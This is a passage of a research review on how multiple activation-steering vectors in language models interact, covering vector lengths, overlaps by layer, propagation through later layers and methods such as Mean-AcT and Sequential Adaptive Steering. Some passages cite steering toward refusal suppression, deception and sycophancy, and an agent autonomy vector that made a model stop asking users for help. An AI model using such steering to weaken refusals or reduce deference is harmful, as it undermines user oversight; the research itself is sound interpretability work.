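The clearest evidence in these experiments that strength matters is that replacing constant strengths with jointly trained gates raised the average by 33 points without changing the steering directions. Part of that gain comes from training the gates on examples that show both attributes, since the constant strengths were not trained on such examples. Training the gates together instead of separately accounts for 18 of the 33 points, so a strength that works for a vector on its own can be wrong when another vector is added.

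Placement may still account for some of the improvement, because a gate can set a vector's strength close to zero at some layers and concentrate it at others. In an example of Arabic steering on Qwen2.5-7B, the gate was active mainly at particular layers and tokens. The comparison also has no run with constant strengths at a few chosen layers, although both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B and the September settings for these models were available.

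## How do the length and overlap of steering vectors change with depth?

Each layer has its own version of a steering vector, so a vector's length and its overlap with other vectors depend on the layer. Same-layer addition uses vectors from a single layer, and the choice of layer determines how much they conflict. The vectors for two behaviours can combine without interfering at one layer and partly cancel at another, even with the same coefficients.

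### A worked example

Steering vectors that partly oppose each other partly cancel when added, and a longer vector can reverse the effect of a shorter one. The table shows this for two behaviours, A and B, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.4, and includes a perpendicular pair for comparison.

When both vectors have length 1, each reduces the push along the other's direction by 0.4. When A's vector is three times as long, it reduces the push along B's direction by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. B's own vector contributes only 1, so the sum has a net push of −0.2 along B's direction, the opposite of what B's vector was meant to do.

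| Vectors | Cosine | Push on A | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of length 1, sum | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both of length 1, mean | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A of length 3, B of length 1, sum | −0.4 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| A of length 3, B of length 1, mean | −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| A of length 3, B of length 1, sum | 0 | 3 | 1 |

If the longer vector is $r$ times as long as the shorter one and their cosine similarity is $c$, adding both multiplies the shorter one's push by $1 + rc$. That push reverses when $c$ is below $-1/r$. Giving each vector its own coefficient can correct this. In the example, tripling B's coefficient gives both behaviours a push of 1.8.

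### The same pair at different layers

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured the lengths and overlaps of steering vectors by layer to show why summing them fails. They used this to motivate their own method, which rotates the activations instead. The vectors were for five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) and five personality traits (deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy).

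For the traits on Llama 3.2 3B, they compared the vectors at three layers by the ratio of the longest to the shortest. The last column applies the rule above to those ratios.

| Layer (of 28) | Longest vector relative to shortest | Cosine below which the shortest reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.8 | −0.36 |
| 14 | 1.4 | −0.71 |
| 21 | 1.6 | −0.63 |

At layer 7, the weaker trait is reversed if the two vectors are moderately opposed, but at layer 14 they would have to be strongly opposed. Different traits also had the longest vector at different depths, so adding the sum at another layer can change which behaviour dominates. Across the models and attribute sets that Ghasemi and colleagues compared, trait vectors varied more in length than tone vectors, particularly in early layers.

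The overlap between vectors also varied. At layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine similarity was −0.45 for concise and expert, and +0.46 for casual and empathetic. If the vectors are equally long, adding each pair with coefficients of 1 moves the activation 0.55 vector lengths along both the concise and expert directions, but 1.46 along both the casual and empathetic directions. A coefficient that suits one pair would be more than two and a half times too strong or too weak for the other. Across layers, some pairs went from nearly perpendicular to strongly opposed, and others from aligned to opposed.

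The concise and expert vectors may conflict partly because of how Ghasemi and colleagues made them, which was by contrasting answers to opposite instructions. The expert instruction asked for advanced terminology and research citations, while the opposite of the concise instruction asked for extensive background and elaboration. Both would tend to produce long answers, so the expert vector may contain some of the verbosity that the concise vector points away from. Different contrast instructions might give a smaller overlap.

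Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that choosing a single layer can't eliminate interference and only determines which pattern of interference applies. That is a little too strong for two behaviours, since their vectors may be nearly perpendicular at some layer. It is more convincing for larger sets of behaviours, because five tones make ten pairs, and a layer that suits one pair may be bad for another.

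Researchers can't choose a layer by overlap alone, because the vectors also have to work there. On Llama 3.1 8B, Ghasemi and colleagues added the humorous and sycophantic vectors together at layers from 4 to 28, with the same coefficient throughout. The traits scored 0.7 out of 10 at layers 4 and 28 and 6.1 at layer 16, but at layer 16 the coherence score fell to 50 and much of the text was gibberish. A sweep with a fixed coefficient isn't enough to choose a layer either, because a smaller coefficient might have kept the text at layer 16 readable.

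It is also unclear how much of the failure of summing comes from unequal lengths. On Llama 3.2 3B, Ghasemi and colleagues recorded the improvement of whichever targeted attribute improved least:

| Attributes steered at once | Tones | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.41 |
| 3 | −0.99 | −0.14 |

The traits lost less than the tones, whereas they should have lost more if unequal lengths were the main problem. The comparison is rough because the model already showed the tones much more strongly than the traits, which left less room to improve the tones, and because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall as the number of scores grows. Still, the result is not evidence that length matters more than overlap.

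### Attributes that hardly overlap

Kang and colleagues made the same two measurements for language, conciseness and refusal suppression on their four Llama and Qwen models, but found very different overlaps. The cosine similarity between the vectors for any two attributes stayed close to zero at every depth, and its sign was not consistent across models. The choice of a shared layer would therefore hardly affect how much these vectors cancel.

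Language and conciseness were the one partial exception. Their vectors had a slight positive overlap in late layers, which was larger for languages that the models split into more tokens. Kang and colleagues think this may reflect text length more than any shared behaviour.

Both studies include a brevity vector. It opposed the expert-tone vector in one study and was nearly perpendicular to the language and refusal-suppression vectors in the other, so it makes little sense to call an attribute easy or hard to combine without saying which attribute it is combined with.

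The vectors for different languages overlapped. Their cosines were about 0.6 to 1.0 in early layers and fell with depth. Some of this overlap arises because every language vector is a difference from the same English average. If the averages for German, French and English were three perpendicular vectors of equal length, "German minus English" and "French minus English" would still have a cosine of 0.5. Any steering vectors that share a baseline will overlap for the same reason.

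The raw steering vectors grew sharply in length with depth on all four models. In early layers, the vectors for all three attributes were short and similar in length. In later layers, the language and refusal-suppression vectors became much longer, while the conciseness vectors stayed comparatively short. The conciseness vector would therefore contribute the least to a sum of raw vectors at a late layer.

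This looks like the opposite of the pattern in *ORBIT*, where lengths were most unequal early. The different attributes may fully explain this, but the measures also differ. Ghasemi and colleagues report ratios, whereas Kang and colleagues plot the lengths themselves, and on such a plot vectors of length 0.1 and 0.28 look alike next to one of length 10. The two sets of vectors could even show both patterns at once. Either way, a researcher can't assume the lengths are balanced at a given depth without measuring them.

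### One coefficient at several layers

Injecting vectors at separate layers avoids summing vectors of unequal length, but their growth with depth causes a different problem when one global coefficient controls them all. A vector's effect depends partly on the length of the residual stream it is added to, which also grows with depth. Heimersheim and Turner observed in 2023 that the stream's length rises exponentially through the layers of several models, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). In Llama 3.2 1B, the mean length rises about a hundredfold, from 9.26 at the first layer to 941.86 at the last, according to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model tested, but at different rates even within one model family.

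The effect of a global coefficient then depends on whether the steering vectors grow in length with depth as fast as the residual stream does. This table uses invented lengths to show the three possibilities.

| | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the residual stream | 10 | 40 |
| Raw vector that grows with the stream, coefficient 1 | 2 (20% of the stream) | 8 (20%) |
| Raw vector that grows slowly, coefficient 1 | 2 (20%) | 3 (7.5%) |
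| Vector rescaled to length 1, coefficient 4 | 4 (40%) | 4 (10%) |

If a steering vector's length grows in proportion to the residual stream's, using the same coefficient at every layer gives about the same relative push at each. If the vector grows more slowly, as the conciseness vectors may have done, the relative push weakens with depth. Rescaling every vector to length 1 makes the absolute push equal, so the relative push is larger at earlier layers, where the stream is smaller.

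The 2024 study applied one coefficient to vectors at layers 11 to 15, where the difference was probably modest, but Wicaksana and colleagues used one coefficient for vectors as far apart as layers 10 and 31. Unless those vectors grew in proportion to the residual stream, some traits got a much larger relative push than others, so the traits differed in the strength of steering as well as in the layer where it was applied.

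Kang and colleagues avoided this by choosing a strength for each attribute and model. On three of the four models, they used a higher strength for conciseness than for language, which they added at an earlier layer. This would be expected when the residual stream grows with depth, though conciseness may need a higher strength at any layer.

It is more direct to measure a steering vector's length as a fraction of the length of the activation it changes. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares two kinds of vector for imitating an author's style, one computed from contrasting activations and one predicted by a trained network. At layers 18 to 20, both kinds were between 18% and 36% as long as the activation. That range is a plausible starting point for similar vectors, but it comes from one task and three neighbouring layers.

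### What rescaling to length 1 leaves open

Rescaling stops one long vector from dominating a sum at a shared layer. In the worked example, it brings pushes of 2.6 and −0.2 back to 0.6 and 0.6. It doesn't change the angle between the vectors, so the loss from overlap remains.

The overlap also ties the coefficients together, as Ghasemi and colleagues point out. With two unit-length vectors and a cosine of −0.4, the pushes are

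$$p_A = \alpha_A - 0.4\,\alpha_B, \qquad p_B = \alpha_B - 0.4\,\alpha_A$$

To push each behaviour by 1, the researcher has to set both coefficients to 1.67. To raise A's push to 2 and keep B's at 1, the researcher has to raise A's coefficient to 2.86 and B's to 2.14, because raising A's coefficient alone would weaken the push on B.

Ghasemi and colleagues describe the resulting calibration as a combinatorial problem. Anyone who knows the cosines can solve the equations for a chosen set of pushes. Choosing the pushes is harder, because behaviours need different pushes to become visible, and equal vector lengths don't show which behaviour needs more. Subbiah and colleagues suggest this as one reason why one writing style often dominated the other in their unit-norm means, which had no separate coefficients for rebalancing the styles.

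Models also tolerate a push of a given size better in some directions than in others. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen 3.5 model that could call tools such as web search or ask the user questions. At layer 22, adding the autonomy vector (length 10.58) with a coefficient of 5, a push of about 53, left the model making no tool calls in any of 50 scenarios, which Yap treats as a sign of collapse. At layer 21, a push of about 72 along the tool-use vector left it calling tools in 74% of scenarios, compared with 62% without steering. Any limit based only on size that blocked the harmful push would also have blocked the larger, harmless one.

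### Do perpendicular vectors combine well?

Kang and colleagues conjecture that steering vectors may have to be nearly perpendicular to combine successfully. Their main evidence is that the language vector combined well with the refusal suppression vector, to which it is almost exactly perpendicular, and less reliably with the conciseness vector, which it overlaps slightly in late layers. But this compares only two pairs, which differ in many ways besides their cosines, including how conciseness is scored.

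Kang and colleagues also found that, on Qwen2.5-32B, adding refusal suppression lowered the score only in German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with the refusal-suppression vector in late layers. But they injected these vectors at layers 12 and 28 of a 64-layer model, so the late-layer overlap isn't the overlap where the vectors were injected. When vectors are added at separate layers, the overlap between the later vector and what remains of the earlier one at that later layer is more relevant.

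The sign of the overlap also doesn't easily explain the lower scores. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped positively in the late layers, so by the arithmetic above they should have reinforced each other. Reinforcement could still lower the scores by making the push too strong, but that problem has a different remedy from cancellation. Kang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and the relationship imperfect.

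Other work gives the hypothesis some support. *PERSONA* (2026) held one personality vector fixed while varying a second that was nearly perpendicular to it, and found that each had negligible effects on the other's trait at several layers. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* trained personality vectors one after another, which made them nearly perpendicular and, it reports, independently controllable. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) doesn't involve steering, but it found that the similarity between a model's representations of concepts predicted errors on combinations of those concepts in most settings.

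Removing overlap by making steering vectors perpendicular has had mixed results. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that adding two positively correlated vectors steered too strongly, while adding one and subtracting the other steered too weakly. Making the vectors perpendicular solved both problems. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all five personality vectors strictly perpendicular made them steer substantially worse, so the researchers corrected only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

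The two results may differ because the corrections differ in size. Removing an overlap of 0.5 leaves a vector with 87% of its length, while removing one of 0.9 leaves 44%. With five traits, removing the overlap with each of the other four can shorten a vector further. The correction may also remove features the vector needs. Agreeable and open-minded answers probably share some features, and a vector without them may no longer produce either kind of answer.

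### Perpendicular vectors that change the same behaviour

Two steering vectors that are perpendicular (cosine of zero) at the layer where they are added can still reinforce or cancel each other's effects on behaviour, depending on how later layers use them. Suppose a later component responds to $x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of activation along two perpendicular directions. Adding 1 along either direction raises its response by 1, and adding 1 along both raises it by 2. If another component responds to $x - y$, the same two additions cancel there.

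Several experiments have found nearly perpendicular vectors with similar effects. The two kinds of style vector described above had an average cosine between −0.03 and −0.05 and imitated an author with comparable accuracy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector made to reduce sycophancy with vectors for critical personas. The persona vectors achieved 68% to 98% of the sycophancy vector's effect, although their cosines with it were all below 0.17 in absolute value. If they had worked only through that overlap, they should have achieved less than a fifth of the effect at equal strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* cautions that cosines near zero don't show that two vectors work through separate mechanisms.

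Yap found something similar with five vectors for an AI agent's traits: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, but all five made the model less likely to ask the user for help, even the deference vector, which should have made it more likely.

Two problems weaken this evidence. First, most of the vectors came from different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret. Only tool use and risk calibration shared a layer, and their cosine was −0.065. Second, Yap counts any run without a question to the user as autonomous, even if the model is too damaged to call any tool. The number of tool calls other than questions to the user is a better measure, and it rose significantly with the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors but not with the other two.

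*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one direction that controls refusal can change how strongly a model represents another, even when the two are perpendicular. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test of independence, in which removing either direction must leave the other's representation unchanged in later layers.

For steering, the simplest check is to add each vector alone and score every behaviour, since a cosine can't capture effects that arise only in later layers. Comparing the cosine with the outcome for each of the 171 pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested would be a much larger test of the hypothesis. That test would also need a control using random vectors of the same length, which Zeng and colleagues say they didn't run. If a random vector weakened a trait as much as another trait's vector did, the cause would be the length of the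 added vector and not a conflict between the two behaviours.

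## What happens to an early vector before a later one is added?

When a researcher adds two steering vectors at separate layers, the layers in between process the first vector before the second is added. They may shrink the first vector, change its direction or leave it mostly unchanged.

### The difference between the two placements

None of the steering papers discussed here gives the following derivation. It is a first-order approximation, so it treats the response of the layers in between as proportional to the change they receive, which is accurate for very small changes.

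Let $v_a$ be the first behaviour's vector at layer $a$, and $v_b$ the same behaviour's vector at a later layer $b$. The second behaviour's vector at layer $b$ is $w_b$, and the coefficients are $\alpha$ for the first behaviour and $\beta$ for the second. The matrix $J$ describes how a small change at layer $a$ comes out at layer $b$. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate at layer $b$ per unit of change in one coordinate at layer $a$. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines such a matrix as an average over many texts:

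$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_b}{\partial h_a}\right]$$

Here $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the residual stream at layers $a$ and $b$. If the layers in between did not respond to the change, $J$ would be the identity and $v_a$ would reach layer $b$ unchanged.

Adding the vectors at separate layers shifts the residual stream at layer $b$ by

$$\alpha J v_a + \beta w_b$$

Adding both at layer $b$ shifts it by

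$$\alpha v_b + \beta w_b$$

The difference between the two placements is therefore

$$\alpha\,(J v_a - v_b)$$

$Jv_a$ is the propagated shift, or what the early vector has become by layer $b$. If $Jv_a$ equals $v_b$, the two placements have the same effect.

The second behaviour's vector doesn't appear in the difference. In this approximation, using separate layers only replaces $v_b$ with $Jv_a$, which may overlap with $w_b$ more or less than $v_b$ does. Separating the layers therefore doesn't in itself keep the first vector from interfering with the second.

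Here is an example with two dimensions and both coefficients at 1. The first behaviour's vector is $v_a = (1, 0)$ at layer $a$ and $v_b = (1, -0.5)$ at layer $b$. The second behaviour's vector at layer $b$ is $w_b = (0, 1)$, which $v_b$ partly opposes. The table gives three possible effects of the layers in between on $v_a$.

| Placement | What reaches layer $b$ from the first vector | Total shift at layer $b$ | Push on the second behaviour |
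|---|---|---|---|
| Both at layer $b$ | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Separate, opposition removed on the way | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.8, 1.1) | 1.1 |
| Separate, opposition increased on the way | (0.8, −0.9) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Separate, propagated shift equals $v_b$ | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Adding the vectors at separate layers more than doubles the push on the second behaviour in one case and nearly eliminates it in another. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect one result over the other, so whether separation helps depends on $Jv_a$, which has to be measured.

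### Propagated shifts in models steered to reason

Sinii and colleagues measured how the shift from a steering vector propagates to later layers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate steering vector for each layer by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers to maths problems. They then ran each model with and without the vector from one layer and, at every later layer, subtracted the residual stream of the unsteered run from that of the steered run. They compared the difference at each token with the vector they had trained for that later layer.

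The next table shows their results for a vector at layer 11, because the separate-layer run in the 2024 study used layers 11 to 15, though in a different model.

| Later layer | Cosine with that layer's own vector, Qwen | Cosine with that layer's own vector, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 13 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Over gaps of ten layers or more, the cosine was mostly about 0.1 or lower. Sinii and colleagues describe the propagated shifts as nearly orthogonal to the later vectors, which fits the long gaps better than the short ones. Two random directions in a residual stream with several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.26 is more overlap than chance would typically produce.

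The cosine is also low partly because the shift varies from token to token. After one layer on Qwen, the shifts at individual tokens had an average cosine of 0.84 with their common direction. Dividing 0.49 by 0.84 gives a rough cosine of 0.58 between that common direction and layer 12's own vector. The common direction is closer to what $Jv_a$ stands for in the derivation, but 0.58 is still far from 1.

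A difference at layer $b$ may matter less by the end of the model, because the remaining layers transform it too. Sinii and colleagues compared the average shifts that vectors from different layers produced at the final layer of Qwen. Every pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, except pairs that included the last layer's vector, which has no later layers to pass through. Vectors that looked unrelated halfway through the model had fairly similar effects on its output.

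These numbers may not carry over to vectors for myopia or sycophancy. Each reasoning vector was trained separately, with nothing tying the vector at layer 12 to the one at layer 11. If several directions at a layer can improve reasoning, two runs may produce different ones. Sinii and colleagues partly tested this at layers 14 and 15 by training additional vectors perpendicular to the original. Each additional vector improved accuracy less than the one before, so the choice of direction isn't arbitrary, though separate runs could still produce somewhat different directions.

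### Why behaviour vectors may differ

The vectors for different layers in the 2024 study are related by construction. The two versions of each question differ only in the last token, the answer letter. A token in this kind of transformer receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at all earlier positions are identical in both versions. The difference between the two runs at layer $b$ must therefore come entirely from how the layers in between transformed the difference at layer $a$. If those layers applied the same $J$ to every question, averaging over the questions would give $v_b = Jv_a$ exactly, and the two placements would give the same result.

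In practice, $J$ depends on the question. Suppose an early layer represents only the chosen letter, as +1 for A and −1 for B. The myopic answer is A as often as B, so the differences average to zero at this layer. Later layers combine the letter with the text of the options. They convert +1 into "chose the myopic answer" when A is the myopic option, and −1 into the same thing when B is. The differences at the later layer then average to a strong myopia vector, even though the earlier vector is zero.

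For this kind of vector, the propagated shift should resemble the later layer's own vector if both layers come after the model has connected the letter with its meaning. If the first layer comes before that point, the later vector contains information that the earlier one lacks. Panickssery and colleagues found that myopia vectors from neighbouring layers resemble each other, which is compatible with this prediction, but they compared $v_a$ with $v_b$, not $Jv_a$ with $v_b$. The prediction also concerns the prompts that produced the vectors, whereas steering written answers changes many tokens at once, and attention carries part of each change to later tokens.

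### Do later layers undo the change?

Evidence on whether later layers remove the first vector is contradictory. If they did, little of it would be left to interfere with the second.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), a study of whether language models can notice changes to their own activations, compared the residual stream with and without an injected vector. Over the layers after the injection, the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the component along the injected vector decayed exponentially. The study concludes that the network actively weakens the perturbation.

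The rising cosine alone is weak evidence of correction, because the stream usually gets longer with depth. A perpendicular shift of length 5 gives a cosine of 0.89 when the stream has length 10. If the shift stays the same and the stream grows to 40, the cosine rises to 0.99. The decaying component is better evidence, but it shows only that the shift no longer points along the original direction. For example, a shift that goes from (4, 0) to (1, 6) loses three quarters of its component along that direction but grows from length 4 to about 6.1.

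*One Model, Many Minds* (2026) found the opposite pattern with learned vectors that give one model several roles. The angle between the steered and unsteered activations at the last token grew from about 12° at the steering layer to over 40° at the final layer. If the shift was perpendicular to the unsteered activation, its length relative to that activation roughly quadrupled. The angles also differed more between vectors in deeper layers, so the growth wasn't the same for every vector.

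Changes also persisted in a third measurement. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) steered a model at layer 17 and divided the length of the change at each later layer by the length of the unsteered activation. When they steered the residual stream, this ratio stayed large throughout the later layers. It was 10 to 100 times as large as when they steered the attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a layer draws on.

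Injection strength may explain some of the disagreement. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage in steps, and altered their internal signal of how far the refinement has progressed. After an injection at layer 6, probes in the final layers gave nearly the same readings as without it, but injections that pushed the signal to extreme values left a lasting difference. If ordinary chat models also correct small changes better than large ones, doubling the first vector's coefficient could more than double the effect that remains at the second vector's layer.

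Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, also found that a change of natural size had little effect. They gave Qwen and Llama models prompts with scrambled worked examples, for tasks such as translating English words into Spanish, and replaced the activation at the last token with the one from a prompt with correct examples. Replacing it at a single early layer had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at that layer and all later ones. Later layers may have overridden the replacement or kept drawing on the scrambled examples at earlier tokens.

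If the layers in between reduce the first vector to half its size, it interferes less with the second, but a researcher could get the same reduction at one layer by halving its coefficient. Fading is therefore an advantage of separate layers only if the first vector keeps its effect on the behaviour it is meant to steer while losing its overlap with the second vector. None of these five studies measured that.

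### When the pushes are large

Steering often makes changes too large for a first-order approximation. In the experiment by Shih and colleagues, the steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they had little effect when scaled down to natural size. The vectors were for word-level tasks in settings chosen for a strong effect, so behaviour vectors may work at smaller sizes.

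The matrix $J$ also varies between prompts. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared the matrices for single layers across inputs. On one measure, the directions a layer responds to most strongly had a similarity between inputs of about 0.8 in early and late layers, but less in intermediate layers. So a single average $J$ is least accurate in the middle of the model, where researchers usually steer.

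Large pushes add a further effect, because the second vector enters activations that the first has already changed. Let $G$ stand for all the layers after $b$, let $x$ be the shift from the first vector at layer $b$, and let $y = \beta w_b$. The interaction between the two vectors is

$$\big[G(h_b + x + y) - G(h_b + x)\big] - \big[G(h_b + y) - G(h_b)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the second vector when the first is present, and the second bracket is its effect alone. If the later layers were linear, the two would be equal. Otherwise, the leading part of the interaction is proportional to $\alpha\beta$, so halving both coefficients cuts it to about a quarter but halves the intended pushes. Lower coefficients should therefore reduce this kind of interference whether the vectors are added at one layer or at separate layers.

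Adding both vectors at layer $b$ produces the same kind of interaction, with $x = \alpha v_b$ instead of $\alpha Jv_a$. In both cases, the second vector comes from an unsteered model. Van der Weij and colleagues suspected that such interactions do less harm than merging, but the formula does not imply that they are generally smaller or larger at separate layers.

### Estimating each vector after steering the layers before it

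One remedy is to compute the later vectors from activations that already include the earlier steering. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, do this in a method called Mean-AcT, which steers one behaviour at many layers. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe the procedure in terms of source texts, such as harmful prompts, and target texts, such as harmless ones:

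1. At the first layer, subtract the average activation on the source texts from the average on the target texts. The result is the first layer's steering vector.
2. Run the source texts again with this vector added, and record their activations at the next layer.
3. Subtract the new source average from the target average at that layer. The result is the second layer's vector, which covers only the gap that the first vector left.
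4. Add both vectors and repeat the process at the next layer.

Suppose the gap between the averages is 4 at the first layer and 5 at the second, and the first vector's shift of 4 shrinks to 3 by the second layer. Mean-AcT then adds a vector of length 2, bringing the total to 5. A second vector computed from the unsteered model would add 5, bringing the total to 8 and overshooting the target by 60%.

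In the notation of the derivation, with a coefficient of 1, the second vector is

$$r_b = v_b - J v_a$$

This is the difference between the two placements with its sign reversed. The length of $r_b$ relative to $v_b$ would therefore measure how much the placement of that behaviour's vector matters. If $r_b$ is close to zero, the early vector has already produced almost all of the effect that the later one would have.

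Rodríguez and colleagues report that vectors estimated layer by layer steered more effectively than vectors all estimated from the unsteered model. But when Nguyen and colleagues applied this layer-by-layer correction through all the layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the remaining gap shrank and then levelled off above zero. They attribute this to the layers continually creating new differences, and their own method adds a term for the gaps left at earlier layers.

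Plain vectors can work at several layers despite the risk of overshooting. In *CircuitSteer* by Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), contrastive activation addition reduced the unwanted behaviour more at several layers than at one in four of the five tests where both versions kept the text acceptably fluent. The researchers argue that repeated, well-aligned additions stop later layers from undoing the steering.

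Mean-AcT corrects for an earlier push towards the same behaviour. The same correction would do little if the earlier vector targeted a different behaviour. To recompute the wealth-seeking vector after adding the myopia vector, a researcher would record activations for wealth-seeking answers and for other answers with the myopia vector active, then subtract one average from the other. To first order, the myopia vector would shift both averages equally, so the shift would cancel and the wealth-seeking vector would not change. Recomputing it would help only with higher-order effects.

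### Sequential Adaptive Steering

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* proposes a method called Sequential Adaptive Steering for steering several behaviours. It gets its steering vectors from classifiers instead of from differences between average activations. For example, a classifier for extraversion is trained to separate the activations of extraverted text from those of introverted text, and the direction that separates them best becomes the steering vector.

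The method gives each trait a layer of its own, with each later vector at a deeper layer, so it is a form of separate-layer injection. The search for layers excludes the first and last few. The diagram on the *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* poster shows three vectors in a model with labels at layers 1, 12, 15, 20 and 25. The training goes through the traits in order:

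1. Train the first classifier on unsteered activations at the first chosen layer.
2. Add its vector at that layer with randomly varying strength, and record the activations at the second chosen layer.
3. Train the second classifier on a mixture of these shifted activations and unsteered ones.
4. Train the third classifier on activations shifted by both earlier vectors, again mixed with unsteered ones.

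Varying the strength is important. The random pushes spread the activations out along the direction of the propagated shift, and they do so equally for both classes. That direction becomes less useful for telling the classes apart, so the classifier gives it less weight. A simplified model shows how much less. Assume that the activations originally vary equally in all directions and that the classifier is a linear discriminant, a close relative of the logistic regression used in the paper. If $w$ is the original direction and $u$ is the direction of the propagated shift (with length 1), the new direction is

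$$w' = w - \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}\,(w\cdot u)\,u$$

Here $s$ is the spread from the random pushes relative to the original spread. Training removes half of the overlap when $s = 1$ and 90% when $s = 3$. The new vector becomes nearly perpendicular to what the earlier vector has turned into by that layer, and the derivation depends on the overlap between these two.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* measures the overlap between the vectors for all five traits with matrices of cosine similarities. Independently trained vectors had substantial correlations, such as between extraversion and openness, and these were much smaller with sequential training. Mistral and Qwen models showed the same change. But the matrices directly compare vectors that belong to different layers, so they don't measure the overlap between a later vector and the shift that an earlier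 one causes at the later vector's layer.

The main test steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct toward high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model responded to 44 statements from a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Steering | Extraversion (aim: higher) | Neuroticism (aim: higher) | Agreeableness (aim: lower) | Perplexity |
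|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independently trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved the three traits by a total of 3.3 points in the intended directions, compared with 0.7 points for independent training. It also raised perplexity less, by 46% rather than 173%. This is the strongest evidence so far that vectors at separate layers can interfere badly and that adjusting the later ones helps.

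The baseline of independently trained vectors also used separate layers. The paper calls this baseline "naive" steering and defines it with each vector at a later layer than the one before, although in one place it gives the formula for a sum at a single layer. The experiment therefore compares two ways of making vectors and doesn't test adding them at the same layer.

The cause of the baseline's failure is also uncertain. All three of its traits moved slightly in the right direction while perplexity nearly tripled, which looks more like damaged text than vectors cancelling each other. The correlation the paper singles out, between extraversion and openness, can't be the cause because the test didn't steer openness. The paper attributes the failure to later classifiers receiving activations unlike those they were trained on. That would make them classify less accurately, but a steering vector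 adds the same direction regardless of the activations. The damage must therefore come from the direction itself or from how later layers respond to the combined steering.

The choice of layers mattered at least as much as sequential training. At random layers, even vectors trained sequentially to protect against interference hardly changed neuroticism, lowered extraversion and reduced agreeableness by only 0.17.

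With 44 statements for five traits, each score is based on about nine answers, and the table gives no margins of error. The steered answers also show some spillover between traits. In response to "I see myself as someone who has few artistic interests", the steered model wrote that it was "a total diva" who always had to be the star of the show, which is extraverted but doesn't address art.

### A direct test

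For behaviour vectors, researchers have measured the outcomes of steering at separate layers, the similarity between vectors from different layers, and the size of the overall change that steering causes in later layers. The link between these measurements is still an inference, because none of the studies above compared the shift that an early behaviour vector causes at a later layer with that layer's vectors for the same behaviour and for a second behaviour.

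The 2024 experiment would be a good place to test this. A researcher could add the myopia vector at layer 11 of Llama 2 7B Chat, record the residual stream at layer 15 with and without it, and compare the difference with the myopia and anti-immigration vectors at layer 15. If the difference resembles the layer-15 myopia vector in both length and direction, then for this pair it should hardly matter whether the vectors are added at one layer or at separate layers.

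A second run could add both the average propagated shift and the anti-immigration vector at layer 15, and add nothing at layer 11. If this reproduced the results of separate-layer injection, a single merged vector could replace the two separate ones. If it didn't, the benefit or harm of using separate layers would have to come from changes that differ between tokens and prompts, which no fixed vector at one layer can reproduce.

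## How are the layers chosen, and can the choice change during generation?

Injecting steering vectors at separate layers requires choosing a layer for each behaviour, and the number of possible assignments grows quickly. With 32 layers and four behaviours, each at its own layer, there are 32 × 31 × 30 × 29 = 863,040 assignments, even with fixed coefficients. Testing each behaviour alone at every layer takes only 128 runs, so researchers usually choose the layers one behaviour at a time and hope that the choices still work when all the vectors are present.

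Layers chosen for each vector separately may not work best when the vectors are combined. The best layer for one behaviour may already be assigned to another, as happened on Mistral, where three of the four traits that Wicaksana and colleagues steered had the same best layer. The best layer for a vector may also change once another vector has altered the activations.

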